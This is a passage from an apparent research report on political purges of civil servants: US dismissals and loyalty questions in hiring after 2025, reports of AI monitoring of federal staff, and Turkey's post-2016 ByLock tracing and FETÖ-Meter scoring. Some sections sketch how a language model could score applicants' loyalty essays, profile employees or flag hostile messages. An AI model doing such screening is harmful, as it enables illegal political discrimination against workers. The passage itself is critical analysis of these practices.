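On 29 June 2026, while that appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Sen. Van Hollen's office, describes a brief by members of Congress who support the immigration judges. They argue that because *Slaughter* was about the heads of agencies, it does not control *Jackler*. They also warn that the MSPB's reasoning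 has no clear limit, since many other career employees exercise some government authority.

*Slaughter* also affects ordinary staff. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that, the day after the decision, the Supreme Court refused to hear a former MSPB member's challenge to her firing. The president can now replace the board members who hear federal employees' appeals. Employees who still have a legal right to appeal may no longer have an independent board to appeal to, although they can still challenge the board's decision in court.

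On 26 October 2026, a trial judge in New York rejected the administration's theory in the case of Maurene Comey, who had been a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years. She received an "outstanding" rating in every annual review from 2019 through 2024 (Bednar 2026, *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*). In July 2025 the Justice Department fired her by email, citing only Article II and "the laws of the United States". She alleged that it actually fired her because of her father, James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump, or because of her own presumed politics.

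The government defended Maurene Comey's firing by arguing that prosecutors exercise powers that belong to the president alone, so Congress may not regulate their removal. In *Opinion and Order* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers, and that a lower court could not discard that precedent because more recent decisions seemed to conflict with it. He found that the firing violated the Civil Service Reform Act and Comey's right to due process. Comey had apparently taken another job, so Furman awarded reinstatement and back pay only up to 20 December 2025. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

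*Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on 4 December that another federal judge had since let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead. But the Supreme Court will probably decide the issue, and the order in which cases reach it may affect the result. Ricketts, whose organisation filed a brief supporting full-court review in *Jackler*, wants that case to reach the court first. She reads the court's 2021 decision in *United States v. Arthrex* as effectively accepting civil service protection for patent judges with similar jobs. She worries that a less favourable case, *Rogoff v. Trump*, is moving faster through the Ninth Circuit.

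If the administration wins broadly, the president could dismiss anyone who counts as an inferior officer without reclassifying their post under Schedule Policy/Career, and Congress could not restore their protection by ordinary legislation. If the administration loses, it could still rely on Schedule Policy/Career, whose main legal defence is an interpretation of the civil service statutes.

### Which removals look political

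The strongest evidence of a political motive comes from the Justice Department. Wagner reports that the people it fired included staff who had worked on cases against Trump and against participants in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Comey's record makes it implausible that she was fired for poor performance, though Furman could find her removal unlawful without deciding why the department did it.

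Government Accountability Project's complaint alleges that the administration fired inspectors general, removed or sidelined employees for carrying out the previous administration's policies, and dismissed workers who had signed letters of concern to their agencies' leaders. The complaint also quotes officials' public remarks. Before becoming vice president, J.D. Vance said he would advise Trump to fire every midlevel bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". Russell Vought, now the head of OMB, said in 2024 that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected" and reluctant to go to work. Vought's remark fits Montagnes and Wolton's model, in which a purge is partly meant to change the behaviour of those who remain.

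The probationary firings look much more like indiscriminate cost-cutting. OPM chose people mainly by how recently they had started a job, which is a poor guide to their opinions, even if nearly all the new recruits had joined under Biden. Deferred resignation was voluntary, but employees who disliked the administration were probably more willing to accept it, so the offer may have changed the political makeup of the workforce without any screening.

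The government can also weaken job protection when it defends a mistaken dismissal. Ricketts writes that, according to the evidence, the Justice Department fired Jackler and Jaroch after mistaking them for probationary employees. Instead of correcting the error, the department told the Merit Systems Protection Board that the attorney general could fire them for any reason or none. An error in a staff list thus led to a precedent that the administration can use to fire people deliberately.

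### The arguments for and against easier removal

OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, sets out the administration's case. Presidents have to delegate decisions under hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions to career staff and can't check them all. Like the America First Policy Institute, OPM argues that strong job protection for these staff therefore weakens democratic accountability. OPM says Schedule Policy/Career posts will remain nonpartisan career jobs, and that it wants to remove people who perform poorly, engage in misconduct or intentionally subvert presidential directives.

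History also partly supports OPM's position. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which created the merit system, made hiring competitive but left most removals to managers' discretion. Its drafters thought managers would have little reason to fire people for political ends if they couldn't give the vacancies to supporters. In 1912 Congress required a stated cause and written notice for removals. Veterans gained a right of appeal in 1944, and other employees gained it later. As late as 1963, a federal appeals court allowed an agency to remove a policy-making official simply because his superiors thought he was unsuitable to advance their policies.

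The Pendleton reformers' reasoning applies only to patronage. A leader who wants obedience doesn't need to replace employees with friends, because the threat of dismissal may be enough to influence them, and neutral hiring offers little protection against that threat.

OPM cites a 2024 survey of Department of Health and Human Services staff as evidence of poor performance. Thirty percent said that their unit had poor performers who typically stayed in their jobs and continued to underperform, and less than a quarter believed that their unit had none. The complaint is real, but the survey doesn't show that appeal rights cause the problem. In *At-Will Employment*, the Partnership for Public Service examined American states that have already made public employees at-will. It found no consistent gains in performance and a greater risk of politically motivated removals. The Partnership is a nonprofit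 that opposes the new schedule, so it has a stake in the result, but these states' experience is more relevant evidence than a survey about how common poor performers are.

OPM received 40,500 public comments on its rule, of which 94% opposed it and about 5% supported it. These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because people who write to an agency about civil service procedure are not a representative sample of voters. The comments matter more in court, where OPM has to show that it considered the serious objections. Bednar argues that it ignored or misrepresented many of them.

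The administration's two main complaints also call for different remedies. If removing poor performers takes too long, Congress could shorten the procedure for all employees and keep an outside appeal. Deliberate obstruction is a stronger reason to treat policy posts differently, and an agency should be able to dismiss someone who sabotages a lawful order. But sabotage normally leaves evidence that the agency could show to an independent judge, and Schedule Policy/Career lets the agency dismiss the person without producing any.

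## Loyalty criteria in hiring, personnel databases and the monitoring of staff messages

An incumbent who no longer needs a reason to dismiss staff still has to decide whom to dismiss and whom to hire instead. To judge loyalty, the incumbent can ask people about it, look them up in existing records, or read their messages to each other. In the United States, official documents show in detail what the government asked job applicants. The evidence that it read staff messages for signs of disloyalty is much weaker and comes mostly from unnamed sources.

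### The essay question in federal job applications

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a hiring plan that would bring in only skilled people "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". OPM and the White House published the Merit Hiring Plan in May 2025. Parts of the plan had long had support from both parties, according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025). But the plan also directed agencies to give four short essay questions to applicants for most jobs at grade GS-5 or above, a threshold that excludes only the most junior posts. The third question asked how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". Applicants had to pick one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them and explain how they would help implement them.

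The question asked which of Trump's policies mattered to the applicant personally, which goes further than asking how an applicant would contribute to an employer's goals, as any employer reasonably can. A policy adviser who can't discuss a relevant policy is probably a weak candidate, but agencies also used the question for jobs that don't involve making policy. American Federation of Government Employees' *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Stay* (2025), a brief by three unions that sued over the question, lists postings for a meat cutter, a practical nurse and a crane operator.

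A group of public employees in environmental jobs complained to the Office of Special Counsel in June 2025 that the question broke laws against political discrimination in hiring. OPM then sent agencies softer guidance without publicising it, telling them to treat the essays like a cover letter, not to score them and not to use them as an "ideological litmus test". Applicants who left the answers blank would still be considered. Those who answered had 200 words per question and had to certify that they had not used a consultant or an AI model. An OPM spokeswoman denied that the questions had ever been a litmus test, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025) reports. After the unions sued, Kupor added that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions could not take account of political beliefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal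 Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*.

However, OPM still wanted agency leaders to see the answers. Under the June guidance, the hiring manager read them first and forwarded those of recommended candidates to the leaders. In October 2025 Trump told agencies to set up committees, including senior political appointees, to approve new hires. OPM and OMB instructed those appointees to use their own judgement and not routinely defer to others' recommendations. The unions ask what purpose the essays could serve at that stage if nobody may judge applicants by their politics. They also quote an OPM official as telling agencies in a training session that having this information before a final offer was "a very specific priority for this administration". That quotation comes from a declaration by one of the unions' own lawyers, so it is weaker evidence than the written guidance. In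 February 2026 OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) again required the committees to follow merit principles.

The question had appeared in more than 5,800 job postings by early November 2025. *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the unions, puts the total at more than 70,000 by September 2026. It is documented that agencies asked the question widely and that political appointees could read the answers, but it is unknown how often appointees read them or whether anyone won or lost a job because of an essay.

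Four federal workers described their experience to the court under pseudonyms. One was a statistician who had lost her job at the Department of Education and then saw a nearly identical job advertised with the question included. She read all 198 executive orders that Trump had issued by then and wrote about one on charter schools, although it had no bearing on the job. She opposed the policy, so she discussed only the parts she could present favourably. Her essay is a case of preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold because of expected rewards or penalties. Another worker, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), stopped applying for jobs that included the question. The unions chose these witnesses, so their accounts don't show how common such reactions were. But if many people reacted like this, the question would have changed who applied and what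 they wrote, even if no official acted on an answer.

The unions sued in November 2025. Their claims, listed in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, include violations of free speech and the Privacy Act. Seven months later the judge had still not ruled, and the unions asked an appeals court to order him to rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026).

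Judge George O'Toole paused the question on 11 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026), he thought the unions would probably succeed in showing that the government has no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of civil service applicants. The pause lasts until he orders otherwise, and he has yet to decide the case. According to Wagner's *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (2026), he also found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they had already received. Agencies may therefore still hold political essays by people they have since hired.

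### How software could score the essays

A language model could score these essays using a guide written by the agency. The guide might award points for naming a specific order, praising its purpose and proposing concrete steps, and deduct points for hedging. Software would give the model each essay with the guide and the job description, and ask for a score from 0 to 10 and the phrases that justified it. Staff could mark a few hundred essays themselves and revise the guide until the model roughly agreed with them. The agency could then rank the applicants or reject everyone below a cut-off.

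It could also skip the guide and use software to measure how closely each essay resembled essays by trusted appointees. This method wouldn't require anyone to define loyalty, but it would make low scores hard to explain.

Using AI to read the essays would save a lot of labour. If each of the 70,000 postings drew 100 essays of 200 words, a person who spent two minutes on each essay would need about 117 years of full-time work to read all seven million. AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read all the essays, with the scoring guide attached to each, for roughly $10,000.

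The score would partly measure how well people wrote what the agency wanted to read. The statistician might easily have outscored a sincere supporter who wrote badly. An agency that wanted to exclude open critics might not care, since critics who refused to pretend would still score poorly. (How accurately anyone can infer loyalty from such material is a question for the evidence on prediction.)

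No public source shows that an agency scored the essays this way. OPM's written instructions forbade scoring by any method, and the unions' brief describes officials, not software, reading the answers.

### AI in the wider hiring process

OPM does want agencies to use AI on job applications more generally. Its *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* reports that hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average and argues that agencies have been too cautious about AI. In a memo of 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) advised agencies to adopt AI throughout the hiring process.

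The memo mostly concerns when a use of AI counts as "high-impact" under government policy. Agencies must take extra precautions with high-impact systems, such as testing them in advance, assessing their effects and monitoring them for harm. A system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone, including their access to a job. Hiring tools are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

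In Kupor's view, agencies can use AI to summarise an application, recommend rejecting it or rank it against others without the use being high-impact, as long as an official independently checks the underlying documents and reaches her own conclusion. The use is high-impact if the official merely approves the software's output, or if nobody can trace a score back to the applicant's responses and the agency's adopted scoring criteria.

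Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this test. He told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the extra precautions (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). The objection seems right. An official who sees a ranking before she opens the files will struggle to ignore it, and an auditor can't easily tell whether she did. Agencies also apply the test themselves, and the memo gives rejected applicants no right they could enforce in court.

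Kupor never mentions the essay questions. His rules would make covert loyalty scoring difficult to defend, since loyalty should not be among an agency's adopted criteria. It is easier to imagine an AI tool processing the political answers in routine use. The essays were part of the packet that went to managers, so a tool that summarised the whole packet would have summarised those answers too, unless someone had excluded them. It is not known whether any agency used a tool in this way. The court's order came only 15 days after the memo, so agencies had little time to use such tools on the essays, but the order does not cover essays they already have.

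### Private databases of allies and opponents

Private groups have also gathered political information. The best-known effort was the personnel database of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation think tank's plan for the next conservative administration. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Heritage hoped to have up to 20,000 names in the database by the end of 2024. The online questionnaire asked people to describe their political philosophy, name a person who had influenced it, and say whether they agreed with various statements, including that the president should be able to pursue his agenda without hindrance from unelected officials.

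The database and its questions are documented, because anyone could open the form. Presidents have always wanted political appointees who share their aims, and there is nothing improper about a think tank collecting CVs from such people. Heritage wanted about five times as many names as there are political posts. This is weak evidence that it was preparing to replace career staff, because a recruiter would want several candidates for each post.

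Trump disowned Project 2025 during the 2024 campaign. After the election, NBC News reported, citing an unnamed source, that his transition team was receiving names from the database. The number of people who got jobs through the database is unknown.

Other groups have compiled lists of people to remove. The Associated Press reported in June 2024 that the American Accountability Foundation, a small conservative research group, was looking for federal employees who might obstruct a second Trump administration. Heritage had given it $100,000. Its researchers searched social media posts, career histories and political donations, and took tips from conservative contacts. The foundation published a "watch list" of Homeland Security officials in October 2024. In early 2025 it posted photographs and details of federal employees it linked to diversity programmes, many of them Black staff at health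 agencies.

The foundation published these lists under its own name, so their existence is documented, but the government's use of them is much less clear. The administration was abolishing diversity programmes anyway, so someone who appeared on a list and later lost her job may have lost it because of that policy. An incumbent could still benefit from such lists, because the Privacy Act limits the records that federal agencies may keep about people's political expression but doesn't bind a private group that publishes the same information.

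The foundation's researchers investigated their targets one at a time. Software could instead match the whole federal payroll against donation records and public social media accounts, and a language model could write a short profile of each person. The software would confuse people who share a name, and a small donation made years ago is weak evidence of how someone does her job.

### Personnel files in communist states

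Communist parties built a far more complete system with paper records. In the Soviet Union, a party committee at each level kept a list of the posts it had the right to fill or approve and a list of people suitable for them. This system, called the *nomenklatura*, covered factory directors, newspaper editors and university rectors as well as government officials. The committee's staff kept a file on each candidate, which typically contained a questionnaire, an autobiography, references from superiors and a record of awards and reprimands.

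China adopted the system and still uses it. A Chinese official's dossier, or *dang'an*, begins at school and follows the person from job to job. Teachers, employers and party branches add assessments, which the official normally has no right to read. The party's organisation departments consult the dossiers when they choose people for senior posts.

These files mattered because party committees controlled nearly every desirable job, so an official with a bad file could not simply apply elsewhere. The American databases have had no comparable power. A career applicant unknown to Heritage could still get a federal job, and the Merit Hiring Plan's essay was a single answer written by the applicant, with no informants' reports attached.

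The files were also less informative than their length suggested. Superiors tended to write references in stock phrases, partly because a subordinate's disloyalty reflected badly on them. Officials also falsified their own records. In 2014 the Chinese Communist Party began checking officials' files nationwide for false ages, qualifications and career histories.

In the paper system, a clerk had to know whose file to fetch. AI would remove that weakness. A language model could search millions of files for, say, anyone whose supervisor had once hinted at doubts about them. But it could not extract much from references that describe every official as politically reliable and hard-working.

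The US government holds much of the information such dossiers would need, but in separate places. Agencies keep performance ratings, disciplinary records and security clearance files, and OPM holds personnel data on most of the civil service. DOGE obtained access to OPM's records in early 2025, and unions have challenged that access in court. It is unknown whether anyone has combined those records with political information.

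### The weekly emails and AutoRIF

On 22 February 2025, OPM emailed federal employees asking for about five bullet points on what they had done the previous week. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, wrote on X that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. OPM then told agencies that replies were voluntary, and several agencies told their staff not to answer. The request became weekly, and OPM ended it in August 2025.

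It is less clear how the replies were used. NBC News reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people, that they would be fed into a large language model that would judge whether each person's work was critical. Rozenshtein writes that DOGE did use AI this way, but the NBC report described only a plan. Musk publicly described the exercise as a check that employees had a pulse and could answer an email, which would have little need for a language model. The claim should therefore be treated as reported by unnamed sources, and any effect on dismissals is unknown.

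Rozenshtein also describes the use of Llama 2, for which there is better evidence. *Wired* reported in May 2025 that it had seen materials showing DOGE staff at OPM using the model to sort replies to the deferred resignation offer. This is the closest thing to a documented case of the administration running employees' messages through a language model. But the obvious purpose was to find out who had accepted the offer, and nothing in the report suggests that the model was used to assess anyone's politics.

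Some accounts of automated firing also mention AutoRIF, short for "automated reduction in force", which the Defense Department developed more than two decades ago to help carry out layoffs. *Wired* reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff appeared to be editing the software's code. Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that they had helped produce a web-based version that was easier to use.

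AutoRIF is poor evidence of loyalty screening. Layoff rules rank employees by their type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings, and software can apply those rules without information about anyone's opinions. A manager could still make the layoffs political by marking down critics' performance or by choosing which offices to close, and the software would then process those layoffs faster. Neither report established that AI was selecting people to dismiss.

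### Reports that AI was reading staff messages

The most serious allegation comes from April 2025, when Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications. According to two unnamed people, the appointees said DOGE was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including in Microsoft Teams, the agency's chat and video-call software. The appointees also said DOGE would look for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source said that staff had heard the same thing. One manager reportedly warned colleagues to be careful about what they said, typed and did.

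Reuters interviewed nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE's operations for the article, but only a few of them spoke about this allegation, and they described a warning. None claimed in the article to have seen the software or its output, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using it. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to Reuters' questions.

After the article appeared, the EPA said it was "looking at AI to better optimize agency functions" but denied using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The denial was narrow because an agency could scan messages without basing a personnel decision on the results. The EPA did not directly address whether it was monitoring staff.

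The account of the warning relies on unnamed sources, the EPA has denied using AI in personnel decisions made with DOGE, and it is not known whether any scanning took place. Later coverage sometimes obscured this uncertainty. For example, *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025) attributed to Reuters the claim that the technology was already in use at the EPA, which Reuters had not been able to establish.

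The allegation is technically plausible. An administrator can export chat messages from an agency's own system, and a language model can label each one as hostile, neutral or supportive. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer, told Ivanova that the government may always have been able to look at employees' email but that agencies had not been doing so. She added that discriminating against civil servants for partisan reasons is illegal.

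The appointees may also have exaggerated or misunderstood what DOGE was doing. A rumour of monitoring is easy to spread and can make people careful even if no software exists.

In July 2025 the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising the agency's leadership. The agency did not need AI to identify them, because it could check the signatures against its staff list. This suggests that an incumbent would gain most from message scanning by finding people who had kept their objections private.

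### Attempts to establish what DOGE did

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) filed freedom of information requests with the EPA, the VA and DOGE in spring 2025. It cited reports by Reuters and *The Guardian* that workers at the EPA and the VA were under surveillance for their attitudes to Trump and Musk, and asked who was doing the monitoring and with what systems. It is unclear what the requests have produced. The administration has argued that DOGE, as part of the president's executive office, is not subject to the public records laws.

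The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had more authority but did little better. From March 2025 to September 2026, it examined which information systems DOGE teams at six agencies could use and what controls protected the data. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reports that the GAO found the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, including human resources systems. The GAO could not determine how much access they had.

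The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission answered some questions but withheld other information, citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau confirmed various levels of access to eight systems but complained that the auditors did not understand how the executive branch manages personnel. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration gave incomplete information, and its general counsel disputed the GAO's legal authority to conduct the audit. The Small Business Administration and the VA did not respond to the requests about access.

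Agencies may have had ordinary reasons for some of this. Lawyers often tell clients to disclose as little as possible during litigation, and an agency's refusal to give an auditor information does not show that it was screening its staff. The GAO replied that such concerns did not reduce its legal right to the information, and that it had routinely obtained and protected similar material in earlier audits.

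The audit was about access and security, so even full answers might not have shown whether anyone was searching messages for political opinions. The reports that EPIC cited concerned two agencies, the EPA and the VA. The EPA was not among the GAO's six agencies, and the VA was one of the two that never replied.

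## How Turkey scored and dismissed officials after 2016

Turkey's navy has scored its staff for loyalty, and the admiral who designed the system has explained it in interviews. The system was one part of a much larger purge that followed the failed coup of 2016. It is unclear whether any American agency has scored its staff for loyalty.

On the night of 15 July 2016, more than 8,000 military personnel took part in an attempt to overthrow Turkey's elected government. They bombarded parliament, attacked the hotel where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was staying, took the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on demonstrators. More than 250 people died. The coup collapsed within hours, and the government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania.

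### The case against the Gülen movement

Gülen's movement ran tutoring centres, student houses, a bank and media businesses. Turkish prosecutors, as summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), say it picked out bright students, educated them and placed them in public institutions, where they worked in cells of up to five people whose members did not know about the other cells. Prosecutors also accuse it of stealing civil service exam questions and fabricating evidence to get non-members dismissed. The government calls it FETÖ, the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation.

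If this account is right, a Gülenist official might have looked like a model employee, with excellent exam results and quick promotions. That gave the government a reason to look beyond conduct at work, but it also made ordinary success suspicious.

Much of what the movement did was public and legal. Turkish courts acquitted Gülen of leading a terrorist organisation, and the acquittal became final in 2008. The National Security Council, which advises the government, did not plainly call the movement a terrorist organisation until May 2016, seven weeks before the coup. Many people had used its schools or bank for ordinary reasons. Official figures put the number of soldiers who joined the coup at 8,651, or 1.5% of the armed forces.

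### Dismissal by decree

The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 and kept it in force for two years. In that time it dismissed 125,678 public servants by emergency decree, 13,682 of them from the armed forces, according to *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, a report by Turkut and Yıldız (2021) for the civil liberties group Statewatch. The decrees simply listed people's names in an annex. One decree, published on 1 September 2016, removed 50,875 civil servants 48 days after the coup attempt. More than half worked for the education ministry, mostly as teachers.

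The decrees covered people who belonged to a terrorist organisation, but also anyone with a "link or connection" to one, or to a group that the National Security Council considered a threat. They did not define these terms or give reasons for individual dismissals. Citing the Turkish justice ministry and a Council of Europe body, Turkut and Yıldız list eleven criteria that officials combined to draw up the lists:

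- payments to Bank Asya, the movement's bank, or to other companies that the decrees closed
- use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app
- police or secret service reports
- social media contacts
- donations to organisations that the decrees closed
- websites visited
- residence in student dormitories that belonged to those organisations
- children at schools that the decrees closed
- subscriptions to Gülenist periodicals or to others that the decrees closed
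- information from colleagues or neighbours
- managing or belonging to a trade union, association or foundation that the decrees closed

Most of these are digital traces or entries on a membership list, so officials could look them up without interviewing anyone. Most of the recorded activities were also legal at the time. Bank Asya had a licence until July 2016, and the government closed 1,125 associations only after the coup attempt.

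Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, lost his job under the September decree. He had belonged to a union and a teachers' association that the government later closed. His account at Bank Asya also received a deposit worth about €1,020 in February 2014, after Gülen had allegedly urged his followers to support the bank. Yalçınkaya said he had opened the account to receive his pay for a school project run jointly with the education ministry, and the bank's records don't give a reason for the deposit.

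In December 2016 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that Turkey needed to act quickly against people clearly implicated in the coup. But it argued that officials could not have thoroughly considered tens of thousands of cases within a few weeks. It preferred suspensions, which would have removed the immediate danger and left time to examine the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights later made a similar suggestion in the Ukrainian lustration cases. The commission also pointed out that the measures allowed under Turkey's 1983 emergency law do not include dismissing civil servants. The government replied that its decrees had the same legal force as that law. A review commission later reversed a minority of the dismissals.

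### How officials identified ByLock users

ByLock offered encrypted messages, calls, file sharing and email. Anyone could download it from Google's app store between early 2014 and early 2016. A new user chose a username and password and did not have to confirm a phone number or email address. Two people could communicate only after adding each other's usernames or codes.

Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, believed Gülenists were using the app to communicate secretly. In early 2016 it gained access to the main server, in Lithuania, by methods it has kept confidential. The data included 215,092 registrations and about 17 million messages. MİT began sharing data from the server with other state bodies in May 2016, before the coup attempt.

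Users had not registered under their real names, so officials had to identify them. A 2020 Turkish police report describes how they did it. MİT first found the nine IP addresses that ByLock's server had used (an IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet). Officials then searched Turkish internet providers' records for connections to those addresses and matched each one to the mobile phone or home internet subscriber who appeared to have made it.

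This method identified the person who paid for the line, who was not always the person using it. It also missed many users. In November 2014 the app's administrator blocked a range of Turkish IP addresses, so people using those addresses had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's address. Officials could trace only connections made before the block or when the VPN failed.

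MİT sent prosecutors a first list of ByLock users in December 2016 and a revised list of 129,862 in March 2017. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. Software called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had redirected the connections. Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, reports that the chief prosecutor blamed a former employee of a state research council and described the software as a Gülenist plot to associate innocent people with ByLock.

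About 1,000 of these people were in jail. The prosecutor said he would seek their release only if there was no other evidence against them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation*. Emre İper, an accountant at the newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, was one of those wrongly listed. Bianet reported that he had spent 266 days in custody.

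If all 11,480 numbers were on the March list, about 9% of that list was wrong. The true share may well have been higher, because this figure covers only one kind of error, which the authorities found themselves. One naval officer told Turkut and Yıldız that the records in his case showed him using ByLock for 96 hours straight, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. Another said the navy had reported him and about 2,000 other officers to prosecutors before MİT had confirmed that they were users. MİT later found no trace of the app on his phone.

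The government also had to show that only Gülenists used ByLock. MİT reported that almost all the messages it could decrypt concerned the movement's affairs. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, including Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. But experts whose reports Yalçınkaya submitted pointed out that anyone could download the app, that other apps had similar features, and that the case files contained many messages unrelated to the movement. The evidence is fairly strong that the movement used ByLock heavily, but much weaker that nobody else did. Even if only Gülenists used the app, a committed member of the movement might have known nothing about the coup.

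Police found that Yalçınkaya's account had sent one message, introducing himself by name to another teacher, and received one saying hello. The account had also received group emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government. An earlier police report had classed him as an "orange" user but did not explain its scheme of blue, orange and red. Turkish courts convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, but the European Court of Human Rights later found that the conviction violated his rights.

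More than 90,000 people have lost their jobs or been arrested over alleged ByLock use, according to *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey*, a submission to the UN by Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative.

### How the FETÖ-Meter worked

Officials applied the eleven criteria mostly to civilians. For the armed forces, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed a points system that became known as the FETÖ-Meter. A special unit in his department began work on 11 September 2016. Yaycı chose its staff himself, partly from officers who had been defendants in the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer trials, earlier mass trials over alleged plots against the government. The authorities now blame Gülenists in the police and courts for bringing false charges in those trials. These officers may have understood the movement's methods, but they also had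 a motive for revenge.

The unit gathered data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. Yaycı said a written request was enough to get it. The state's deposit insurance fund supplied 19 million lines of banking data. The unit also checked about a million mobile phone numbers and found 1,500 ByLock users, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018). By then it had examined some 810,000 people, including retired officers and relatives. Turkut and Yıldız argue that the unit had no legal authority to do this because it relied only on an order from the navy's commander.

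The unit then checked each person against a list of criteria, gave points for each match and added them up. Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, published the scorecard in a 2018 book, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. These are some of the entries:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4 |
| Donating to an organisation that the decrees closed | 3 |
| Belonging to such an organisation | 2 |
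| Status and attitude during the coup attempt | 1.8–3 |
| Having a relative whom a decree dismissed | 0.05–2.5 |
| Having an account at Bank Asya | 0.05–2 |
| Having a relative who used or downloaded ByLock | 0.5–2 |
| Fluctuating grades in foreign-language exams | 0.8–1.5 |
| Studying at the academy for staff officers | 0.15–0.7 |
| High ratings from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Early promotion | 0.1–0.3 |
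| A NATO or other foreign post | 0.1–0.3 |
| A high graduation grade | 0.1–0.2 |
| Getting divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Marrying after a very short engagement or none | 0.05 |

The navy was to monitor anyone whose total was below 1, thoroughly investigate those from 1 up to 2, suspend or dismiss those from 2 up to 3, and dismiss everyone with 3 or more. Şener writes that it was almost impossible to score zero, and that the authorities had investigated even people who did.

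Using ByLock was enough for dismissal by itself, so a mistake in matching a phone to a subscriber could end an officer's career.

An officer could also reach the dismissal bands without any link to the movement. Suppose that she graduated near the top of her class, her superiors rated her highly, and she then won early promotion, served at NATO and attended the staff academy. At the top of each range, her score is:

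0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.1

That score is enough for suspension or dismissal. At the bottom of each range, the same career scores only 0.65, and the navy would monitor her instead. So whoever chose the figures within the ranges could decide whether she kept her job.

Simply adding the points also exaggerates the evidence. Officers who do well as cadets tend to get good ratings, which help them win promotion, foreign posts and places at the academy. The FETÖ-Meter could count the same ability five times, as if each success were a separate reason for suspicion. A carefully designed score would give much less weight to each additional sign of the same ability.

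A relative's dismissal could add up to 2.5 points to an officer's score, enough to have the officer suspended or dismissed. That could then raise the scores of the officer's other relatives in the forces. One former officer told Turkut and Yıldız that the navy had dismissed him because his sister, a businesswoman with accounts at more than ten banks, had one at Bank Asya.

Others said they were dismissed for professional success. One said the navy had cited his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States, his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam, his service as a military attaché and his work on sensitive projects. Another showed the researchers a navy document that listed high ratings from supposedly Gülenist commanders, service on interview committees and a "suspicious marriage process".

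### How reliable the accounts are

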